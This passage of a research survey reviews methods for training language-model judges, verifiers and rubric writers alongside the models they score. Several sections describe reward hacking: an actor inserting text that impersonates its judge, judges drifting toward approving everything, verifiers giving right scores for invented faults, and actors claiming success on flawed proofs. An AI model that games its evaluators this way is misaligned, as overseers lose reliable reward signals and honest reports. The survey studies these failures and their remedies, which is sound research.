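| Correct | "Wrong" | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 | −1.4 | −1 | −1 |

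When the advantage is computed from the total reward, a correct answer that the model doubts gets the same advantage as a wrong answer that it recognises as wrong, so the difference between them has no effect on GRPO training. The paper therefore computes separate advantages for the answer and verification rewards, and uses the first to train only the answer and the second to train only the score.

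This assigns credit correctly, but both parts update the same weights, so an update that improves one role can still harm the other. URPO's results show a faint sign of this, even though it already keeps the two kinds of task in separate outputs. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 44.84 to 42.86 when the share of preference data was doubled, and to 42.11 when it was tripled, though differences of that size could be chance.

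### When actor and judge drift together

The most serious risk of shared weights is that the judge becomes more lenient as the actor changes, so the reward rises while the answers get worse. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Cohere's Command R7B on instructions whose requirements a program can check. During training, a language model turned each prompt into a checklist, and the judge, rather than the program, decided whether an answer met each item. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

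When the same weights served as actor and judge without any safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The judge had started to approve almost every answer. Dash and colleagues give two reasons. First, the judge tends to have the same blind spots as the actor, so it is least reliable on the mistakes the actor is most likely to make. Second, with shared weights, the measured reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judge becomes more permissive, and the training objective does not distinguish between them. Once every answer passes, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

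They added several safeguards:

- The judge votes several times on each checklist item, which reduces noise in the reward.
- It keeps training on "gold" examples, for which the correct verdict is known.
- It also trains on the actor's recent answers when its votes mostly agree, using the agreed verdict as the label. This replay data keeps the judge familiar with the current actor but can repeat the judge's own mistakes.
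- A penalty discourages approving votes on items where at least one vote was positive but the answer as a whole did not pass.

The table compares these versions with frozen judges:

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Shared weights, gold examples and a mild penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Shared weights, replay data added, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
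| Shared weights, replay data added, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the differences between the safeguarded versions are too small to rank them. The safeguarded runs also lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show that the method stays stable for the 400 steps over which the unprotected run collapsed.

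With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, the actor neither got worse nor improved. The safeguarded judge, which had help from the gold labels, did a little better. Both were far behind the frozen GPT-OSS judges, and the actor trained with the larger GPT-OSS judge reached 85.0% after 500 steps without collapsing. On this task, the judge's strength mattered much more than whether it learned alongside the actor.

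## Training models to check mathematics (from late 2025)

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to notice a judge growing lenient, as the unprotected judge in Soft-SVeRL did, because researchers can compare its verdicts with known answers or with experts' marks on proofs. Between November 2025 and May 2026, three projects trained verifiers to check solutions or proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on experts, because no program can reliably mark a proof written in ordinary language. The other two needed only known answers or solutions, which many mathematics datasets already contain.

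### Correct scores for the wrong reasons

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, list the proof's faults, and give a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. The verifier works without a reference solution.

The problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website that collects contest problems. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them and revised each over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a sample. The verifier then trained with GRPO on the reward

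$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

where $s$ is the experts' score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if not.

This reward does not depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts score it 0. A verifier earns the full reward if it also scores the proof 0, even if it does so because of an imaginary error three lines later. Anyone who revised the proof on that advice would leave the real error in place.

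Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a *meta-verifier* to give similar ratings. It checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, then became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by invented faults should now earn nothing. The verifier can still miss faults without losing reward, because if a proof has two fatal errors, naming one is enough to justify a score of 0.

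With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier produced both quality figures as well as the reward. Some of the increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly but are no better, and the paper does not include expert ratings from before and after the change that would rule this out.

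Evidence from another group supports the idea behind the reward. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected expert annotations of 888 model-written proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts'. By that standard, about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete explanations.

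Kong and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward directly, using a 35B verifier and testing it on 94 held-out proofs:

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |

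Rewarding the verifier's reasons raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected by 4.8 percentage points, or fewer than five proofs. The mix of training data mattered more. Most of the expert-annotated proofs were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject proofs too readily. Adding about 1,200 correct proofs largely fixed this.

Rewarding a verifier only for its verdict can also damage its writing. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that verifiers sometimes began to repeat phrases or interrupt themselves during training. Some of these analyses still reached the right verdict and earned a reward, which made the symptoms more common. Training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps. The remedy was a second model that withheld the reward from any analysis with these symptoms, without checking the mathematics.

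### What experts add to the meta-verifier

DeepSeek's meta-verifier does much the same job as Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge, but it was trained on expert ratings. The meta-judge increasingly favored high scores. If the meta-verifier had developed the same preference, it would have received less reward whenever the experts disagreed with it.

$R_{\text{score}}$ provides a second safeguard by comparing the verifier's score with an expert's. Even if the meta-verifier overrated generous analyses, a verifier that gave a fatally flawed proof a score of 1 would receive no reward. Meta-Rewarding's judge could raise all its scores without this penalty.

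The meta-verifier's task is also narrower than choosing the "more accurate" of two judgments of a chatbot's answer. That choice involves taste as well as facts, whereas a step in a proof either follows or does not. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is plausible for a long proof because the analysis has already identified the line to examine.

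The experts rated analyses from an early verifier, though. As the verifier improves, its mistakes may become subtler than those in the rated analyses, and the meta-verifier may miss them.

### Rewarding an actor for admitting errors

The verifier next served as the judge for training an actor to write proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the actor to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

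$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = \big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the actor gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. Working through the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score | Actor's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
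| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model scores higher for admitting failure than for bluffing, and much higher for a correct proof. Its best strategy is therefore to find and fix faults before finishing, as the team intended.

The formula rewards the actor for giving itself full marks whenever it estimates that a proof is more likely than not to be correct, rather than for reporting its exact confidence. Suppose a proof is either sound or fatally flawed, and the actor estimates a 60% chance that it is sound. On average, a self-score of 1 then earns 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 from the second term, while a self-score of 0.5 earns at most 0.12. The formula also measures honesty against the verifier's score, so if the actor and verifier miss the same error, the actor's false claim earns full reward.

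The finished model did well in contests when it had a large amount of computation. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts marked the results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90.

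Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the meta-verifier or the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much either contributed. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) adopted most of DeepSeek's reward design for a 550B Nemotron model but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. Their system, which combined three versions of the model, scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The self-assessment reward is evidently unnecessary for that level of performance, at least when separate models check the proofs.

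### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the actor improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, experts labelled the new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
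3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to the experts or is thrown away.

Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give neither a figure nor the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$. The verifier continued to train without new human labels, but it is harder to tell whether it continued to improve, because they do not report its accuracy from round to round. The procedure also depends on a meta-verifier that learned from experts.

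Repeated analysis works well for faults that the verifier detects occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a fault, 64 analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier can never detect the fault, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it.

Moshkov and colleagues found an example in their own system, which accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments from two versions of the model gave it full marks. In a test on 30 problems, it accepted 25 proofs, one of which had an explicit counterexample. A third version of the model judged that proof eight times and gave it full marks every time.

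Models from other companies also overestimated the score. After the 2026 IMO, a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the system's proofs about 32 points in total, which matched the system's own estimate but exceeded the official total of 30. The human graders gave one point on each of two problems, which accounted for the whole difference.

People can also check a sample of the proofs that models have judged, instead of labelling every one. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if five judgments from three models agreed, then had people check a sample from each batch. Each batch combined one source of problems, one way of prompting and one model. The team discarded 12 of the 30 batches because they fell short of the required agreement with human judgments. Without the human checks, all 12 would have been kept. The other 18 averaged 94.3% agreement. The process took under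 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling every proof.

### Training a model only to verify

DeepSeek's actor started each round from the verifier's weights, so learning to judge may have helped it write proofs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests this kind of transfer in a simpler setting. One copy of a model trains only to solve problems, and another only to say whether its own solutions are correct.

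For the second copy, each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and labels each solution correct or incorrect.
3. The method discards malformed solutions and any problem that the model never solved. It then picks 128 solutions, half of them correct, from a wide range of problems.
4. The model judges these solutions, and GRPO rewards it for each correct verdict.

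At no point does the model earn a reward for solving a problem.

The experiments used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, each trained for 1,000 steps on about 17,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy and length over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
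| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training to verify gave about the same average accuracy as training to solve, with much shorter reasoning. At 7B, the model trained to verify did better on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). The AIME gap is based on few problems, although the paper averages 16 attempts at each.

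For the 1.5B model, training to verify matched training to solve, but this means less because training to solve had barely improved the model. The paper's main comparison gives no scores for untrained models, but a separate test of majority voting does for this one. The untrained model scored 52.2% on MATH-500, compared with 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify. On OlympiadBench the figures were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%.

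*Learning to Self-Verify* suggests that the reasoning is shorter because the model has learned when a check is worthwhile. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions of 1,545 problems, and the 7B models had to continue from there. The model trained to verify recovered from the mistakes more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve.

Another, less surprising explanation for the transfer is that the model may judge a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the results, which is often the easiest way. Rewarding correct verdicts would then indirectly reward correct solving too. The paper does not measure how often the model did this.

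Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% at the three model sizes. This was slightly better than either kind alone, except at 3B, where it was no better than training to verify alone. Mixing both tasks within each step worked less well than alternating at all three sizes.

### From answering to judging, and back

The same paper argues that transfer in the opposite direction is weak, so that a model trained to solve problems does not become better at verifying solutions. It tested the models on solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written:

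| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Results from the two smaller models fit the claim. At 7B, however, training to solve improved verification by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to verify. The lack of transfer may occur only in small models, but the paper tested no models above 7B.

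Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 larger models proved and verified mathematics on the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs also rejected more of the invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). The correlation between proving skill and overall verification accuracy was 0.21. With 11 models, only the 0.78 correlation is clearly different from zero. When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was almost always because it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission.

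Training one model to write proofs had a similar effect. When Moshkov and colleagues required eight unanimous judgments, the original Nemotron model accepted 31.6% of incorrect proofs and rejected 22.8% of correct ones. After reinforcement learning on proof writing, it accepted 12.4% of incorrect proofs and rejected 64.2% of correct ones. These rates are approximate because the jury of outside models judged which proofs were correct. The training seems to have made the model stricter but not a better judge overall.

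Other studies also find that training a model to judge improves its answers, but the size of the improvement varies between studies. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also used reinforcement learning, and found that training a model only to critique solutions significantly improved its solving, though far less than training it to solve. Training on both tasks gave the best results for each. The weak baseline in *Learning to Self-Verify* may explain why its results differ.

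Earlier, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate GPT-4o's critiques of 50,000 answers. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 57.1%, compared with 50.4% when it imitated GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. A model apparently learns something from critiques that it doesn't learn from finished answers. But these critiques came from a much stronger model, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would learn from its own judgments.

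### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

The label "incorrect" does not show the verifier where a solution went wrong. DeepSeek paid experts to supply that information. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) obtained it from the model itself by giving the model a reference solution. A model that cannot find an error on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

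The method uses the same model, Qwen3-8B, in two roles. The student reads the problem and an attempted solution, then writes a verdict and feedback. The teacher gets the reference as well. Training makes the student's output more like what the teacher would have written:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^{\star}(\cdot\mid x,y,y^{\star})\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

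$x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt and $y^{\star}$ the reference. $V_\theta$ and $V^{\star}$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for each possible output, and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart they are. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards correct verdicts. The trained verifier works without references.

The student trains on its own outputs. Fine-tuning it on teacher-written feedback instead brought no improvement. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a verifier fine-tuned this way goes wrong once its own wording departs from the teacher's.

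The paper uses one symbol for both the correct answer and the reference solution, so it is unclear whether the teacher always receives the full solution. If it receives only the answer, it can identify a wrong attempt but still has to find the error.

### How the feedback changed

One of the paper's problems asks how many triples of whole numbers $(a,b,c)$ from 1 to 5 make $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, and the actor answered 54. The untrained verifier marked this as incorrect, but then calculated the count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the actor was right. This feedback would not help an actor revise its solution.

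The trained verifier also rejected the answer, and it identified a real mistake, the assumption that all three sums must be odd. They can't all be odd, because they add up to $2(a+b+c)$, which is even. But the verifier then directed the actor to cases with exactly two even sums, which are also impossible. The case that matters has one even sum that is not a multiple of 4. Wu and Raghunathan count this feedback as correct, although its advice about which cases to consider is wrong. In another of their examples, the trained verifier marks an elapsed time of 140 hours as wrong and then gives the correct time as 140 hours.

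Training improved the verdicts more clearly. With an untrained verifier, scores kept rising across revisions while accuracy stalled, a form of reward hacking that occurs without any training. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

Wu and Raghunathan separated the value of the feedback from that of the verdicts by giving the actor the true verdict every time and varying only the feedback. On hard problems, the untrained verifier's feedback, though flawed, raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed to be wrong. The trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points.

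### Gains at test time and in training

At test time, the verifier comments on the actor's solution and the actor revises it, until the verifier accepts it or 20 rounds have passed. The tests used about 150 "hard" problems, which Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and about 150 "hardest" problems, which it never solved in 32 attempts.

Training the verifier raised the loop's accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4% on the hard problems and roughly doubled it, to 5.5%, on the hardest. With the trained verifier, the loop beat Qwen3-32B working without a verifier, which scored 17.8% on the hard problems and 2.7% on the hardest. However, a single attempt by the larger model uses far less computation than 20 rounds of revision. A 4B verifier trained the same way did almost as well as the 8B one, at 26.4% on the hard problems.

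Wu and Raghunathan also tried meta-verification, DeepSeek's approach, by adding a reward based on GPT-5.2's ratings of the verifier's feedback. It had little effect, which is some evidence against meta-verification as a general remedy. But the test was limited because GPT-5.2 had not been trained on expert ratings of such feedback and the verifier was much smaller than DeepSeek's.

The gains in training came from putting the actor inside the loop. Wu and Raghunathan first trained an actor on final answers until it stopped improving. They then continued its training with feedback from the frozen verifier and rewarded it if its last revision had the correct answer. The table averages the two levels of difficulty:

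| How the actor trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Loop with its own feedback, no trained verifier | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Loop with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Practising revision improved even the actor's first attempts, before any feedback, while more training on final answers alone did not. But the trained verifier accounted for only 1.4 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, as the actor did nearly as well by criticising itself. The verifier's contribution was larger after 20 rounds, at 3.9 of 12.9 points. In this experiment, training the judge improved the answers, but most of the gain came from the loop and from a reward based on known answers.

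### Tasks without checkable answers

The method also worked outside mathematics. On a benchmark of chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 11.5% to 42.4% on hard questions and from 1.5% to 21.0% on the hardest. Part of this gain could come from the format, because learning that one answer is wrong narrows the choice when a question has only a few possible answers. These questions all have known answers, and Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method would work for open-ended reasoning.

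A reference would be less useful for judging essays. Most correct solutions to a mathematics problem share an answer, so an answer that differs from the reference is usually wrong, but a good essay can differ from a reference essay in every sentence. A teacher that compared an essay with a reference might treat harmless differences as faults, and the student would learn to do the same.

Even where answers are checkable, some tasks suit self-verification better than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in, with questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Earlier work had found that models could improve themselves on tasks like Sudoku but not on questions of fact, and much of what people ask a chatbot depends on facts.

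Meta-verification should transfer better than the other methods, at least to judgments that make specific claims. If a judge reports that an essay misquotes its source, a meta-verifier can look up the quotation. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) already uses a similar reward for judging images, with a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported problems exist. If it reports that a poem's ending is flat, experts may disagree, and a meta-verifier trained on their ratings would learn an average of their tastes.

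*Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes a related distinction between two problems with rewards based on rubrics or judges. The judge can apply the criteria wrongly, or the criteria can fail to describe what people want. A better judge fixes only the first problem. The second is small in mathematics, since nearly everyone agrees on what a correct proof is, but it could be the larger of the two in open-ended tasks.

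The evidence is mixed on whether learning to judge improves open-ended answers. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) used about 40,000 labelled preference pairs to train a vision-language model to choose between answers, and the model became better at a wide range of tasks. The model that learned from GPT-4o's critiques also improved at general conversation, scoring 6.49 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.79 before training and 5.38 for the version that imitated GPT-4o's answers. In URPO, however, learning to judge did not improve open-ended answers.

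## Whether the judge should change while the answers are trained (2026)

Before training an actor with a judge, a developer has to decide whether to keep the judge's weights fixed. A frozen judge applies one standard, but the actor can become too good for it to judge well or learn to exploit it, as the actor in Cooper did. A judge that keeps learning can keep up with the actor as it improves, but its scoring can also drift, as in Meta-Rewarding, where the judge's average score rose above 4.7 out of 5. A changing judge also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare.

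In 2026, researchers defended both choices, and several groups tried a compromise in which one part of the judge learns and another stays fixed.

### What happens to a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that an actor exploited a frozen judge. The actor was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which they trained on competition mathematics with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the share of approvals was the reward. The team used the correct answers only for evaluation.

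Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure of exploitation. If 73% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves nearly everything is still about 73% accurate. The team therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{b-ac}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,c(1-c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of solutions that are correct, $a$ is the share that the judge approves, and $b$ is the share that are both correct and approved. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are independent of correctness scores 0.

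The coefficient fell steadily during training. The actor's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The actor had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

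The tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while each kind of problem needs different mathematics. If so, a few exploitable prompts could spoil a large training set.

Their remedy keeps the judge frozen and adds a critic. The same model writes solutions as the actor and argues against them as the critic, in up to 150 words. The judge reads both. If the actor earns $r$, the critic earns $1-r$. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's coefficient kept its value for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference.

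Some of that stability may simply come from the actor learning more slowly. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the actor to write solutions. An actor that learns more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length.

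Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating the judge. Their experiments show how a frozen judge fails, but they did not train a judge alongside the actor to see whether it would do better. Training the critic seemed to matter, because frozen critics from outside models brought no improvement in preliminary tests.

### When a fixed rubric falls behind

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, did compare fixed and changing criteria, though in a setting where no weights change. They improved an agent by editing its harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the language model. Their system, RuHarness, works in rounds:

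1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the model turns recurring failures into criteria, such as checking a result before submitting it.
2. A judge that does not know whether each attempt succeeded marks every criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable.
3. The system ranks the criteria by how well they identify current failures and uses the top ten to propose edits.
4. An edited harness replaces the old one only if it scores more than a set margin higher on separate validation tasks.

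The table gives average success rates over five kinds of task, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the model:

| How the harness changed | Tasks used for improvement | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| Edits without a rubric | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| Edits guided by the first rubric, kept fixed | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| Edits guided by all current criteria | 59.1% | 49.0% |
| Edits guided by the ten most useful current criteria | 62.4% | 53.7% |

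Updating the rubric added 9.3 points on held-out tasks, while a fixed rubric did no better than having no rubric. The ablation isolates the effect of the updates well because the model, the tasks and the rule for accepting edits stayed the same. But the size of the gap may be partly due to chance. With the fixed rubric, success on held-out coding tasks fell from the original agent's 65.1% to 57.0%, even though every accepted edit had to improve the validation score.

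The rubric in this experiment was also used only to suggest fixes. Task success determined which edits were kept, so the agent gained nothing by satisfying a criterion without doing the task. The result supports updating a rubric used for diagnosis as old faults disappear, but it is weaker support for updating one used as a reward, which an actor can exploit.

### A criterion that every answer meets

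A fixed rubric can become useless as a reward even if nobody exploits it. Suppose a landlord asks for a notice that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. The rubric gives 0.6 for stating the day and hours and 0.4 for staying under 100 words. Early in training, one of four answers meets both criteria, one meets only the first, and two meet only the second. Later, every answer meets both. The GRPO advantages change like this:

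| Answer | Early score | Advantage | Later score | Advantage | Score with a new criterion | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +1.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the middle columns, the rubric is still correct, but the actor learns nothing from it. The last two columns add a criterion, worth half the total, that the answer must tell tenants to store some water beforehand. Only A and B meet it, so the actor can learn from the group again.

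Near-ties can be worse than exact ties. If the judge gives one of four equally good answers 0.95 and the others 1.0, dividing by the small standard deviation of the scores gives that answer an advantage of −1.7. The actor then learns from noise as strongly as it would from a real difference.

Saturation of this kind is common in practice. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 24.5% of the groups in their training runs had no spread in their scores. In 95.5% of those groups, every answer scored at least 0.8.

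### Training the rubric writer and freezing the judge

Scoring answers with a rubric involves writing the criteria and then applying them. Changing the criteria changes the verdicts even if the model that applies them stays the same, so training the rubric writer is a way of training the judge. This gives the judge fewer ways to drift than training both parts would, because a frozen model still applies the criteria to every answer.

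Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, used Qwen3-8B both as the actor and as the rubric writer, with a frozen Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps. In the first, the model writes one rubric for each prompt and eight answers, and the judge's scores reward the answers. In the second, the model writes several rubrics for a prompt, and each earns a reward for separating a preferred answer $a^+$ from a worse one $a^-$:

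$$R=0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+)-J(q,r,a^-)\big]+0.3\,F(r)$$

$J$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1 for an answer to prompt $q$ under rubric $r$, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format. A rubric under which the answers score 0.9 and 0.6 earns 0.51, while one under which both score 0.9 earns 0.3. Scoring every answer high therefore earns nothing extra, which removes the incentive behind Meta-Rewarding's inflated scores.

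No person labels the pairs. Li and colleagues construct them from the actor's own outputs in three ways:

- **Later against earlier.** The actor's current answer counts as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps before.
- **Right question against wrong question.** The model guesses which question an answer addresses, then answers the guessed question. The original answer wins, much as in Self-Taught Evaluators.
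- **With a rubric against without.** An answer written with the rubric in view beats one written without it.

The paper is inconsistent about which of these the main run used. According to its description of the method, the run used all three, but its ablation lists the main result under the first alone.

The first method assumes that training has made the answers better. If the actor has instead begun to exploit the judge, the method still labels the later answers as winners, and rubrics that reward the exploit get the highest margins. The frozen judge doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the labels.

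Even so, the rubrics improved. With the 1.7B judge, they raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 26.2%, about what guessing would give, to 46.0%. GPT-4.1's rubrics reached 36.6% with the same judge. The gain was larger with Qwen3-8B as the judge (39.7% to 62.4%), although that model had not applied rubrics during training. With Mistral-7B, accuracy fell slightly. On health questions, rankings based on the trained rubrics agreed with those based on experts' rubrics 58.4% of the time, up from 53.0%. This is fairly good evidence that judging can improve without human labels, although agreement on the health questions remained close to chance.

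Much of the improvement came from making the small judge's task easier. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, a trained rubric put 80% of its weight on reaching an area of 144, so the judge only had to look for that number. This is risky because the rubric writer and the actor share weights. If the model gets the area wrong when it writes the rubric, it will probably make the same mistake in its answers, and the judge will reward it.

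### Deciding when to update the rubrics

In a reproduction of EvoLM's fixed schedule, Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that regular updates did not prevent saturation. The share of groups with no spread stayed near 30% until step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. Their own system, RACE, uses the same models but lets the rewards decide when to update:

1. Groups with a useful spread of scores train the actor.
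2. If the scores are nearly equal and the answers are too, the system ignores the group.
3. If the scores are nearly equal but the answers differ, the rubric is probably at fault. The system saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for training the rubric writer.
4. Rubric training starts when too many groups have uniformly high scores and stops when the rubrics are no longer improving.

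A new rubric earns

$$r=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the score differences between the saved answers under the old and new rubrics. If the old difference was 0.02, widening it to 0.04 earns 0.8. Reversing the order by the same amount earns −0.8, even if the old rubric had ranked the answers wrongly. The method can sharpen a distinction that the judge already makes, but it penalises a rubric for correcting one.

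After 500 actor updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks. Actors trained with rubrics from a fixed, prompted writer scored 71.0 when the writer was GPT-4.1 and 70.1 when it was Qwen3-8B. EvoLM scored 71.3. The RACE score comes from three runs, while the others are previously published results. Versions of RACE with parts removed scored between 70.8 and 72.1, but all of them still trained the rubric writer. RACE's lead therefore supports its way of choosing when to update the writer and on what, but is weaker evidence on whether the writer needs updating.

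### Rubrics for reasoning

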